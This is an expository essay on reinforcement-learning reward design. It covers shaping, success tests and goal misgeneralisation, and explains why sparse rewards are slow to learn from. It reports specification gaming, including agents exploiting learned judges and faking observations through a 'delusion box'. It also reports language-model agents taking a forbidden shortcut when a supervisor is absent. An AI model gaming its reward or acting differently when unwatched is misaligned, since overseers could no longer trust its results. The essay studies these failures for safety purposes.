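*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that potential-based shaping is equivalent to changing the initial Q-values in Q-learning. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, keeps a table of these values, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. After each move, it shifts the entry for that state and action towards the reward plus γ times the best estimate in the new state.

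Compare two such learners. One starts with the table Q₀ and receives potential-based shaping. The other receives no shaping but starts with Φ(s) already added to every entry for state s. On the first move, the gap between the old estimate and the new evidence is, for the shaped learner,

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q₀(s′, a′) − Q₀(s, a).

For the other learner it is

r + γ max [Q₀(s′, a′) + Φ(s′)] − Q₀(s, a) − Φ(s),

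which is the same number, because Φ(s′) doesn't depend on the action a′. Both learners therefore change their tables by the same amount, and the argument repeats for every later move. Their tables always differ by Φ(s), which is equal for all actions in a state. If the agents choose by comparing actions, as almost all do, they behave identically.

A shaping potential is an initial guess at the value table, which is where Sutton and Barto advise designers to put their knowledge. If the guess is wrong, the agent can correct it through experience, which it can't do with an ordinary reward bonus.

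The correction can take a very long time, though. Wiewiora cites earlier work showing that if the initial values are below the true ones, the time to find the goal may grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. In deterministic environments, that time stays polynomial if the initial values are too high. A potential that makes the right region look unpromising can therefore greatly delay the first success, even though it doesn't change the best policy.

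Even a perfect potential can fail to help. Müller and Kudenko used the true value function as the potential on a 25 by 25 grid, which made the shaped reward exactly 0 for every optimal move and negative for every other. When they started all the value estimates at 1 or at −1, the agent did not converge within 100,000 steps. If the estimates start at 1, every action turns out worse than estimated, so the agent has to try them all. If they start at −1, a poor action that the agent tries first may look better than the untried ones, so the agent keeps choosing it. Starting at 0 led to fast learning, although performance took much longer to settle.

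They also found that, for any potential that varies continuously, discounting makes the shaped reward negative for very small improvements. At γ = 0.99 and a potential of 0.5, the agent receives a negative shaped reward on any step that raises the potential by less than about 0.005. They propose adding a constant to the potential of all non-final states to match the initial estimates, but this can distort the reward for moving into a final state.

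Wiewiora's equivalence applies to fixed potentials. If the designer updates the potential during training, the best policies still don't change, but shaping is no longer equivalent to any choice of initial values. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of shaping that changes over time, Bahrpeyma (2026) describes the relationship between the speed of these changes and the learner's stability as unresolved.

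### What the designer has to know

The three approaches demand different knowledge, and they fail differently when that knowledge is wrong:

| Reward | What the designer must know | Effect of a mistake about the environment |
|---|---|---|
| Goal reward alone | How to recognise success | The reward stays correct, but the agent may take very long to succeed even once |
| Goal reward plus a potential | How to recognise success, and roughly which states are closer to it | Learning may be slower, but the best policies stay the same |
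| Goal reward plus an ad hoc bonus | How to recognise success, which steps help, how often the agent can collect each bonus, and how large the bonuses are next to the goal reward | The best policy may never reach the goal |

The ideal potential is the value function, but a designer who already had it would hardly need to train an agent. Klassen describes how Ng and colleagues approximated it on a grid where an attempted move succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise goes in a random direction. They assumed that each attempt makes about 0.8 steps of progress, so they used the negative distance to the goal divided by 0.8. This is a good estimate when the grid has no walls. With walls, the distance is as misleading as in the dead end above, but using it as a potential can only misdirect the agent's search, without changing which policy is optimal.

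### How experts write rewards

Even experienced people can write faulty bonuses. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, to write a reward for a small game. The agent moves on a grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty again at random. The aim is to spend as many of 200 steps as possible not hungry. Participants chose only four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

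Sixteen of the 30 participants wrote a reward whose best policy failed the task in at least some layouts. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for being neither. The best policy under this reward is to stand at the water and drink for ever, collecting 0.3 a step. Booth and colleagues used recordings of the sessions to trace such errors to a habit of scoring each state by how good it seemed, which 83 per cent of participants did. Only 30 per cent mentioned how rewards add up over time.

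Of the 30 rewards, 25 led to the right behaviour when food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 did when they were in opposite corners. A small reward for not being thirsty is harmless when the food is close, but when the trip is long enough, the agent gets more reward by staying at the water. The participants knew that the positions would vary, but whether their rewards worked still depended on the distance between food and water.

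In a study by Booth and colleagues, 97 per cent of participants shaped the reward, although every available algorithm could learn from the plain measure of one point per step without hunger. The researchers also tested 107 rewards that participants had tried, all valid in the easy layouts. None did better than the plain measure with PPO or A2C, two of the four algorithms.

They also found that designers fit rewards to the algorithm they are using. Of 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in easy layouts, 15 had discarded another that worked much better with at least one standard algorithm. In a separate experiment with 5,196 rewards, the rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order. A reward may therefore work in the designer's tests only because of the settings used.

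The study covers a single small game, and its plain measure gives reward for every step without hunger, not for reaching a goal once. Even so, most real tasks are far more complicated than this game, so there are more ways to go wrong.

Knox and colleagues found similar problems when they reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driverless cars. They judged that 13 used shaping, for example to keep the car near the middle of its lane or to discourage lane changes. They studied eight of those 13 in detail, and none separated the shaping from the true reward or discussed whether it was safe.

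"Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving" compares the returns of two simple drives under the reward functions of the nine papers that allowed the comparison. In one drive, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the crash the higher return, because the car had already earned so much reward for progress. The other two ranked the drives correctly but penalised collisions too lightly. Under both, driving would earn more than staying parked even for a car that crashed more often than a drunk 16- or 17-year-old driver in the United States. These comparisons leave out discounting, which most of the papers used in training. A reward given only for reaching the destination would not distinguish the two drives, since both would earn 0.

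In the 2024 lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox uses a grid to show how easily a plausible reward can depend on the designer's beliefs. The agent receives 0 for each move towards the goal and −1 for every other move, so the designer has in effect marked every correct move by hand. Knox asks, "What if you misunderstood which actions go to the goal?" He advises first writing a reward for the outcome, without any hints, and keeping any shaping in a separate function. The designer can then track both returns during training and see when the agent is improving only at following the hints.

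### The case for shaping

Potential-based shaping lets a designer use unreliable advice, as recent methods do. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* gets its potential from a model that interprets images and text. The model compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to a goal that the designer has described in words. A second network, trained on these choices, scores each image. The method converts the score to a potential between 0 and 0.9, so that reaching the goal, worth 1, always brings a positive reward.

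An earlier method used such scores directly as the reward, so wrong judgements could teach the agent the wrong task. When the scores serve as a potential instead, wrong judgements can only reduce how much the scores speed up learning. The researchers could therefore use a small model with less accurate judgements, and agents in simulated robot-arm and kitchen tasks still learned in fewer steps.

*Robo-Dopamine* (2025) takes a similar approach to precise manipulation. It trains a model to estimate how far a task has progressed and uses the estimate as a potential, alongside a reward of 1 for completion. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) learns potentials for real robots from a few demonstrations. In all three methods, the designer supplies examples or a description of success, and a trained model replaces the hand-made measure of progress.

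Rewards written by language models are not automatically guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that its own generated rewards lack the potential-based form that would provide this guarantee. A bonus that the agent can collect only once gives it no reason to loop, but may still change which route is best. A bonus on every step may encourage the agent to put off finishing.

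The potential-based form can make rewards easier to tune even when it barely speeds up learning. In *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards for Learning Humanoid Locomotion* (2023), Jeon, Heim and colleagues taught a simulated humanoid to run. They added rewards for staying upright, keeping the body at a set height and moving the legs symmetrically, either directly or in potential form. The potential form sped up learning only marginally, but the results depended much less on the weight given to each term.

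They also had to give up the guarantee, because learning was unstable with the correct discount in the shaping formula. They used Φ(s′) − Φ(s) instead, which adds (1 − γ)Φ(s′) on every step, a small reward for staying in states with a high potential. An agent that stayed for ever at a potential of 0.9 would collect a discounted total of 0.9 from these rewards, nearly as much as from a goal worth 1. The risk was smaller here because a running robot has no such goal to put off.

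Jeon and colleagues note that most successful robot learning uses direct shaping without any guarantee. One reason is that tasks such as running at a commanded speed have no final state to reach, and a dense reward for speed measures the aim itself, as the bioreactor's reward for production does. Even when a task has a clear goal, the agent may never reach it by chance. Knox and colleagues make this point about driving, where success may come only after minutes or hours.

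Trial and error is also quick in simulation. Jeon and colleagues trained 4,096 simulated robots at once, and each training run took about half an hour. A designer who sees a robot going in circles can change the reward and try again the same day. Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 22 had refined their latest reward by trial and error, and seven had closed a loophole after seeing the agent exploit it.

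This approach suits a designer who has a faithful simulator and can recognise bad behaviour. It offers less protection in a poorly understood environment, because the simulator may leave out the wall or trap that makes a bonus harmful. Potential-based shaping is the safer way to add a hint in such an environment.

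## What a goal reward can still get wrong

A goal reward spares the designer from guessing which steps lead to success. But the designer still has to write the success test, and any behavior that passes it earns the full reward.

In OpenAI's simulated FetchPush task, a robot arm is supposed to push a block across a table to a target. The success test checks whether the block is within about five centimetres of the target. In 2018 a user named Chopra reported that an arm had learned to pass the test by moving the table, and the block with it. *Specification Gaming Examples* lists this case with dozens of others. *Specification gaming* is the usual name for scoring well on the stated objective without doing what the designer intended.

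The test measured the block's position in the room, but the designer cared about its position on the table. The two agree as long as the table stands still. Measuring from the table's edge or fixing the table to the simulated floor would have solved the problem, but a designer thinks of either only after realising that the table can move. Krakovna and colleagues argue that assumptions like this one usually involve details the designer never thought of. A distance reward would have had the same fault, since it would have used the same coordinates.

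A success test can also leave out part of the goal. In *Towards Practical Multi-Object Manipulation using Relational Reinforcement Learning* (2019), a simulated arm stacks blocks and earns a reward only when a block is within five centimetres of its place. The arm learned to keep holding the top two blocks in position instead of releasing them. The researchers wanted a tower that stands by itself, so they added a reward term for moving the gripper away.

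### Learned success tests

In many tasks the robot has only a camera, so nobody can write the success test in terms of coordinates. A common solution is to train a classifier to tell images of the finished task from other images, and use its estimated probability of success as the reward.

The classifier also needs examples of failure, and these have to cover everything the robot might do. Robohub's *end to end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering* describes a robot that was supposed to push a green object onto a red marker. The classifier gave a success probability of 1.0 while the object was in the wrong place, because the robot had moved its arm in a peculiar way that did not appear in the training data. A classifier may therefore score very well on a fixed set of test images and still fail as a reward, because the policy's exploration keeps producing images outside that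 set.

*Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) proposed a remedy called VICE, in which the classifier keeps learning alongside the policy. In each round, the robot runs its current policy, the classifier learns to tell the success examples from the states the robot just visited, and the policy then trains on the updated classifier. If the arm finds a strange pose that scores well, that pose becomes an example of failure in the next round and its score falls.

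An obvious worry is that VICE will also label real successes as failures once the policy starts to succeed. Suppose a state makes up a share a of the success examples and a share b of the states the policy visits, and the classifier sees equal numbers of both. The best possible classifier then gives that state a score of

a / (a + b).

A strange pose never appears among the success examples, so a and the score are both zero, however often the policy visits it. A real success that is equally common in both sets scores one half. Real successes therefore still rank above false ones, even when the policy succeeds every time.

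Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a classifier trained once, against states from a random policy, and with the true 0-or-1 reward. These are the average final distances to the goal over five runs, for the version of the task in which the agent has to reach the goal at least once:

| Task | Success examples | Classifier trained once | VICE | True 0-or-1 reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
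| Four-legged walker | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing arm, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the fixed classifier, the walker ended further from its goal, on average, than the three metres at which it started. VICE did better than the true reward on two of the tasks because its graded probabilities also give feedback on near misses, which Fu and colleagues describe as a shaping effect, not because it recognised success more accurately. In the maze, where the agents did learn from the true reward, that reward gave a better result than VICE.

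*End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh et al., 2019) describes a method in which a person occasionally labels images from the robot as success or failure during training. The method selects images that the classifier already rates highly, where a false success would do the most harm. On real robots, policies trained with a fixed classifier succeeded 0 per cent of the time, while policies trained with this method succeeded 100 per cent of the time, after the person had labelled between 25 and 75 images.

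### Vision-language models as judges

Instead of using a classifier, a designer can now ask a vision-language model, which interprets images and text together, whether the robot has finished. This saves a lot of work, but the answers are unreliable for some kinds of task. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested such models on 2,197 manipulation attempts from 14 public sources, 12 of them recorded on real robots. The models were close to perfect when success meant that an object had visibly moved, but close to guessing when it depended on whether two parts had made contact. On assembly tasks with a lot of contact, no model exceeded a balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on successes and the accuracy on failures) of 0.60, where guessing gives 0.50. Most models that other teams had fine-tuned to detect robot failures did worse than general-purpose ones.

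Even a much better judge can be a poor source of reward early in training, when real successes are rare. Suppose an untrained policy succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts, and the judge classifies both successes and failures correctly 95 per cent of the time. Out of 10,000 attempts, the judge passes 95 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures, so only 16 per cent of the rewarded attempts are real successes. With a judge that is right 60 per cent of the time, the figure is 1.5 per cent, hardly better than rewarding attempts at random.

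Policies trained with these judges do learn to exploit them. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), an agent practised fitting a nut, and its only reward was a vision-language model's yes-or-no verdict. The model often gave a yes verdict too early, and the agent learned to collect these false rewards without ever completing the task. *SOLE-R1* (2026) reports the same pattern with general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini, which mostly failed as rewards because the robot found behaviour that looked like progress. The specialised judge in that work was harder to exploit, but its rewards were sometimes too flat or noisy to learn from.

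A model used to judge success can score a run too high or too low. *RoboReward* (2026) shows that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a model built for robotics, gave full marks to a run that ended with a toy monkey held above the towel it should have been lying on. The same model gave two out of five to a robot that had opened a drawer as instructed.

False successes usually do more damage than missed ones. Lin, Baweja and Held (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth State*, tested this on a simulated reaching arm by flipping some of its rewards at random. The arm still learned when the reward missed a very large share of real successes, but its performance dropped sharply as the share of false successes rose. An agent can still learn from the real successes that are rewarded, but each false success encourages it to return to the wrong place.

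Real judges are probably worse than this experiment suggests. If every failed step has the same chance p of receiving a false reward of 1, the expected reward is 1 at the goal and p everywhere else. In episodes of fixed length, this makes the signal noisier but leaves the ranking of policies unchanged. But a vision-language model tends to make mistakes in particular situations, such as when the gripper hides the object. The agent can learn to create those situations, so the best policy may change.

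Designers can reduce false successes if they accept that the judge will miss more real ones. *VLAW* (2026) counts an attempt as successful only if the model assigns a probability above 0.8 to the answer "yes", which substantially reduced false successes. In the example above, a stricter judge that passed half of the real successes and 0.5 per cent of the failures would pass 50 of each, so half the rewards would be genuine instead of 16 per cent.

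### Success tests within the agent's reach

An agent can also pass a test by interfering with the evidence. Krakovna and colleagues describe a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball while people judged its attempts through a camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, so that it only appeared to grasp the ball. Asking a person for labels, as Singh and colleagues do, does not prevent this, because the person sees the same misleading image.

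Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau worked out the extreme case in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011). They imagined a "delusion box" that all the agent's observations pass through and that the agent can program to show whatever it likes. One of the agents they considered, a goal-seeker, receives a utility of 1 the first time its observations meet a fixed condition, and it prefers to receive this sooner. They argue that this agent will use the box.

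The agent fakes its observations because E[γ^T] is larger when it meets its goal sooner. Suppose the real task takes 20 steps and programming the box takes three. At γ = 0.95, doing the task is worth 0.358 and faking the observations is worth 0.857. The agent isn't mistaken about anything, since its goal is a condition on observations and the box is the quickest way to meet it.

Ring and Orseau's agents are idealised planners with unlimited computing power. An ordinary learning agent would have to come across the box by chance before it could learn to use it, so the result applies less directly to a robot arm in a laboratory. Bill Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2012) proposed defining the goal in terms of the state of the world the agent infers from its observations, instead of the observations themselves. An agent that correctly models what the box does would then expect no benefit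 from using it. However, the agent needs a good model of the world, and the designer needs to know how to find "the block is on the table" inside that model.

Tom Everitt, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues studied unreliable rewards more generally in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In state s, the agent sees

r̂(s) = C_s(r(s)),

where r is the true reward and C_s is whatever distortion applies in that state. The distortion might come from a faulty sensor, a mistake in the specification or the agent's own tampering. If any state may be distorted in any way, they prove that no agent can guarantee a worst-case loss of less than half the largest possible one. An agent that sees a 1 in two places can't tell from the rewards alone which of them is real.

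"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" shows that choosing at random can help if only a few states show a false reward. Instead of seeking the highest reward, the agent picks at random among the states whose observed reward is above a threshold. If at most 1 per cent of states are corrupt, its average loss is at most 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. But the proof assumes that good states are plentiful: at least half of all states must have a true reward above 0.5, at least a tenth above 0.9, and so on. A goal reward breaks this assumption, because nearly every state has a true reward of 0. With one real exit and ten squares that falsely show a 1, an agent that chose among them at random would pick the exit one time in eleven.

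A second remedy from Everitt and colleagues suits goal rewards better. The agent learns about each state's reward from several other states as well as from the state itself. If at most q sources are corrupt, a majority vote among 2q + 1 sources gives the right answer. In a laboratory, the sources could be three cameras at different angles, placed so that the robot's hand can block only one at a time.

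### Breaking a vase on the way

Even if the success test is perfect, the agent may do damage that the test doesn't cover. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016) gives the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the robot earns a reward only for moving the box, it will probably knock over the vase.

Suppose the direct route takes 10 steps and knocks over the vase, while the way round takes 14. At γ = 0.99, the direct route is worth 0.904 and the way round 0.869, so the agent breaks the vase to gain less than 0.04. Without discounting, both routes are worth 1, so the agent has no reason to choose the one that spares the vase.

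A designer who thinks of the vase can add it to the success test. In a poorly understood environment there will be other things that the designer hasn't thought of, so researchers have looked for penalties that apply to side effects in general. One of these is *relative reachability*, from Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. On every step the agent loses β × d, where β is a weight and

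d = (1/|S|) × Σ max(0, R(b, x) − R(s, x)).

Here s is the state the agent has produced, and b is the *baseline*, the state that would have followed if the agent had done nothing on that step. The sum is over all states x, and |S| is the number of states. R(s, x) measures how easily the agent could get from s to x. It is the highest value of E[γ^T] that any policy could achieve with x as the goal, usually with a separate discount factor. The penalty therefore grows with the number of states the agent's action has put out of reach.

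Suppose the room has a hundred squares and only the robot's position and the vase's condition matter. That gives 200 states, half with the vase intact. With a discount factor close to 1, R is about 1 for any state the robot can reach and 0 for any it can't. An ordinary step adds almost no penalty, because the robot can always step back. Knocking over the vase puts 100 of the 200 states permanently out of reach, so d is 0.5. The penalty for this applies once, on the fifth step, and the way round is the better route if β is above about 0.075.

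A side-effect penalty depends heavily on the baseline used to measure change. If the agent compares each state with the starting state, it is penalized for changes that would have happened anyway, and may try to prevent them. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a robot that stops a person from eating a dish on a conveyor belt. If the agent instead compares each state with a world in which it never acted, a robot rewarded for rescuing a vase from the belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the robot. Comparing each action with doing nothing for that step avoids both problems, but misses delayed damage unless the agent also predicts each action's later effects.

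The designer has to supply the weight β, a definition of doing nothing, and a description of the world in which an intact vase and a broken one are different states. The agent or the designer also needs to know which states lead to which others. A goal reward was meant to avoid the need for this kind of knowledge, although the agent can learn some of it from experience. The formula also counts every reachable state equally, regardless of what people value. If the robot could also scratch the floor permanently, a scratch would halve the number of reachable states, just as breaking the vase does. A designer who cares more about the vase has to add weights to the sum.

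### Side effects in language-model agents

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) presents a set of small test environments for problems like these. In five of them, the agent sees one reward, while a hidden score measures what the researchers want. In one of these, based on the puzzle game Sokoban, the agent has to push a box out of its way to reach the exit. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it can't be moved again, and a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent gains 50 at the exit and loses 1 per step, while the hidden score subtracts up to 10 more if the box can't be moved back.

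Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, turned these environments into text and gave them to language models. The models saw the grid and the possible actions, but no description of the aim, the rewards or what counted as safe. These are the average scores in the Sokoban task:

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.4 | 28.5 | 8.9 |
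| GPT-5-mini | 41.2 | 34.8 | 6.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 42.4 | 34.1 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 32.3 | 22.8 | 9.5 |

Çağatan and Zhao don't regard these differences as large compared with those in other environments. But the hidden penalty can't exceed 10, so an average of 6 to 9 suggests that the models made the box immovable in most runs. The result shows what the models do when neither the reward nor the instructions indicate that the box matters, but it is little evidence of whether they would be careless if they knew that it did.

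*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives an office version of the same problem. The agent has to migrate a database, and it can either change the structure step by step or replace it irreversibly. A reward for a working database at the end would be the same for both methods.

Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on four of the environments, but not Sokoban. In Absent Supervisor, one of the four, a shortcut to the exit passes through a forbidden square. Using it always lowers the hidden score, but lowers the observed reward only when a supervisor is present. Before training, the models did badly on both measures. After training, the largest model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. Prompts that encouraged exploration delayed use of the shortcut but did not prevent it.

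Çağatan and Zhao attribute this to poor exploration, because the models settled on the short cut before they found the safe route. That explanation seems incomplete. The short cut earns more when the supervisor is absent, so perfect exploration would at best teach a model to take the safe route when the supervisor is present. The designer would have to change the reward to get safe behaviour when the supervisor is absent.

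Another environment, Island Navigation, shows that an agent can also fail when the reward is correct. The agent has to reach a goal without stepping into water, and the observed reward equals the hidden score. The smaller models learned to walk into the water, which stops the penalty of 1 per step, as falling into the trap did in the earlier example. One run with the largest model learned to reach the goal almost perfectly, but other runs did not.

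### The right reward and the wrong aim

An agent can also learn the wrong aim from a correct reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent runs and jumps past monsters and pits to reach a coin. The agent is rewarded only for touching the coin, which ends the level. In the standard game, the coin is always at the far right.

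The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels of this kind until they played well, then tested them on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided the monsters and pits, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level, where there was nothing to collect. To distinguish this from incompetence, the researchers counted failures in which the agent died or got stuck separately from those in which it missed the coin but reached the end. In the second kind, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*, the agent kept its skills but used them for the wrong purpose.

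The success test was correct in every level, in training and afterwards, and running past the coin earns nothing, so the agent's behaviour isn't specification gaming. But when the coin is always at the end of the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the end" earn the same reward, and no amount of training on those levels can separate them. The agent learned to run to the end, perhaps because "go right" is easier to learn than recognising a coin.

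Langosco and colleagues found similar behaviour in other games. In one, the agent earned a reward for opening chests and needed a key for each. Keys were scarce in the training levels, so collecting every key was a good policy. In levels where keys were plentiful and chests scarce, the agent kept collecting keys it didn't need.

They also trained agents on levels in which the coin was sometimes in a random place. The larger the share of such levels, the less often the agents ran past the coin. This helps a designer who knows which two aims the agent might confuse. But if the two aims call for different behaviour in only a few levels, pursuing the right one earns little extra reward. Suppose 2 per cent of levels have a moved coin, and an agent that always runs to the end picks it up by accident in half of those. Its success rate falls only from 100 to 99 per cent, and many training runs would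 end before the agent learned to correct such a small loss.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) build on this point in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*. They prove that an agent trained to near-perfect average reward can still have learned the wrong aim if the levels that would reveal it are rare enough. They propose minimising *regret*, the gap between the reward the agent got and the most it could have got, on the worst level instead of the average one. An agent that runs past the coin on some levels then has a large regret, however rare those levels are. In their grid experiments, training methods that seek out high-regret levels were more robust than training on random ones, though they didn't always find the best policy. The simulator must also be able to produce levels that separate the two aims, so the method can't help if the coin is always at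 the end.

In *Goal Misgeneralization: Why Correct Specifications Aren't Enough for Correct Goals* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed the new partner, even though it lost reward at every mistake. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order.

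A shaped reward could have helped in some of these cases. On any level where the coin is not at the end, a bonus for moving towards the coin would distinguish going for the coin from running right. But on the original training levels, the bonus would mostly have rewarded running right, as the goal reward did.

### One condition to check

Supporters of goal rewards can reply that these rewards at least have only one condition to check, while an ad hoc bonus adds several others. A shaped reward usually also includes a success test, so any error in that test remains, and the shaping can only add more errors.

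Checking also takes little work at the start of training, because so few attempts pass. At the threshold Vasan and colleagues used, an untrained robot reaches its goal about ten times in 20,000 steps, and a person could look at all ten. Singh and colleagues needed a few dozen answers, which suggests that a little checking can help a lot if it focuses on the attempts that pass the test.

A goal reward depends on a single success condition, so an agent that exploits an error in that condition receives the full reward. In a reward with several terms, a mistake in one may be too small to outweigh the others. With a goal reward, a false success is worth as much as a real one, and more if it comes sooner. It may also be easier to find. If random behaviour produces a false success once in a hundred attempts and a real one once in ten thousand, the agent will have practised the false one about a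 hundred times before it first sees the real one.

A test that works for one agent may also fail with a better one. According to Krakovna and colleagues, a strong algorithm may find an intricate way to exploit a slight error that a weaker one would miss. The designer therefore has to keep checking successful attempts throughout training, especially when the success rate jumps. Checking the test would not have saved the vase or led the CoinRun agent to the coin. To catch those problems, the designer has to look at what else changes when the agent succeeds, and at whether the training levels separate the intended aim from simpler ones.

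The argument from a single condition is strongest when the condition is a direct physical measurement that the agent can't interfere with, such as a block's position relative to a fixed table. A designer can read such a test, list the ways to pass it and rule out the bad ones. The argument is much weaker when a vision-language model decides what counts as success. The test is still nominally one condition, but it consists of billions of learned parameters, and the designer can find its errors only by looking at what it accepts.

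## The cost of waiting for the first success

Even when the success test has no errors, a goal reward can be impractical because the agent may take too long to succeed for the first time. This time depends largely on how much progress the agent loses when it makes a mistake.

### A chain and a corridor

Suppose an agent has to make n correct moves in a row to reach a goal. In each state, one action advances the agent by one state and the other returns it to the start. The agent isn't told which is which, and the order can differ from state to state, so it begins by choosing at random.

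Let E_k be the average number of moves the agent needs to get k states away from the start. It first has to get k − 1 states away, which takes E_(k−1) moves, and then it makes one more move. Half the time this move advances it, and half the time it puts the agent back at the start with all of E_k still ahead. So

E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + ½E_k, which gives E_k = 2E_(k−1) + 2.

Since E_0 is 0, the next values are 2, 6, 14 and 30. In general, E_n = 2^(n+1) − 2, so each extra state roughly doubles the wait.

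In a plain corridor, a wrong action moves the agent back only one state, or leaves it in place at the closed end. Random movement therefore reaches the far end in n(n + 1) moves on average, which is on the order of n².

Koenig's doctoral thesis, *Goal-Directed Acting with Incomplete Information* (1997), analyses a version of the chain and a "quicksand" environment. In quicksand, as in the corridor, a mistake sets the agent back only one step, but each state has two actions that lead back and only one that leads forward.

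| Correct moves needed | Corridor | Chain with returns to the start | Quicksand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 110 | 2,046 | 4,062 |
| 20 | 420 | 2.1 million | 4.2 million |
| 40 | 1,640 | 2.2 trillion | 4.4 trillion |

At a thousand moves a second, the 20-move chain takes about 35 minutes on average and the 40-move chain takes about 70 years. Quicksand is slower still because random movement drifts away from the goal, although no single mistake is serious.

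The corridor is easier because each move forward has a matching move back. Koenig shows that in any environment with this property, the average time for random search grows no faster than the number of available actions multiplied by the distance to the goal. That can still be far too long if there are many states. Every turn of a Rubik's cube can be undone, but the cube has about 43 quintillion positions, and solving it by random turning would take roughly that many turns.

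### Why the values stay at zero

Whitehead (1991) proved that if all its values start at zero, a Q-learning agent with a goal reward wanders at random until it first reaches the goal. A learning agent ought to do better than this, because it can remember what it has tried. But until the first success, both the reward and the best value in the next state are 0, so each update leaves the table unchanged. An action that the agent has tried a thousand times has the same value as one it has never tried. Koenig points out that if the agent broke ties by a fixed rule instead of at random, it could go round in a circle forever.

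Whitehead worked out the expected time to the first success for environments with a regular structure, where only the distance to the goal matters. If a random action that changes this distance is more likely to lead away from the goal than toward it, the expected time grows exponentially with the greatest distance the agent can stray. When the probability of moving away is 0.55, every ten further steps of possible distance multiply the time by about seven. When both directions are equally likely, the time grows only in proportion to that greatest distance.

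In many real tasks, the chance that a random action brings the agent closer to the goal is probably below one half. Whitehead's example is a robot that tries to build an engine by fitting parts together at random. The parts have to go on in roughly the right order, so most of the robot's actions are useless or make the job longer.

The same problem affects agents that use neural networks instead of tables. Catacora Ocana, Capobianco and Nardi (2023), in *An Overview of Environmental Features that Impact Deep Reinforcement Learning*, explain that if every reward so far has been zero, the expected return looks the same for every policy, so a method that improves its policy by following the slope of the expected return has no slope to follow. They cite the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, in which DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, never scored a point in 50 million frames of training.

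### A penalty that makes the agent try new actions

Whitehead proposed adding a helper, such as a critic who sometimes tells the agent whether its last action was good. Even occasional comments would keep the search time from growing exponentially, but the critic has to know the right actions.

Koenig and Simmons (1993) showed in *Complexity Analysis of Real-Time Reinforcement Learning* that no helper is necessary. They kept Q-learning as it was and changed the reward from 1 at the goal to −1 for every step. The number of steps to the first success is then at most a constant times n³, where n is now the number of states. This bound holds however the agent breaks ties between actions of equal value.

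With a penalty of 1 per step, an action's value falls below zero as soon as the agent tries it, while untried actions keep their starting value of zero. An agent that always takes the highest-valued action therefore chooses untried actions first.

Here is a run on a chain that needs three correct moves, with no discounting. The states are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and whenever the two actions tie, the agent takes the one that returns to the start.

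| Move | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Action | return | advance | return | return | advance | advance | return | advance | advance | advance |
| New value of that action | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

In states 1 and 2 the agent makes the mistake once and then avoids it. It reaches the goal on its tenth move, while random movement takes 14 moves on average. The gap is small here but grows very quickly as the chain gets longer.

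The general bound comes from adding up the table. Let V(s) be the highest value in state s. When the agent moves from s to s′, the value of the action it used changes from V(s) to −1 + V(s′), so the sum of all the values in the table falls by

1 + V(s) − V(s′).

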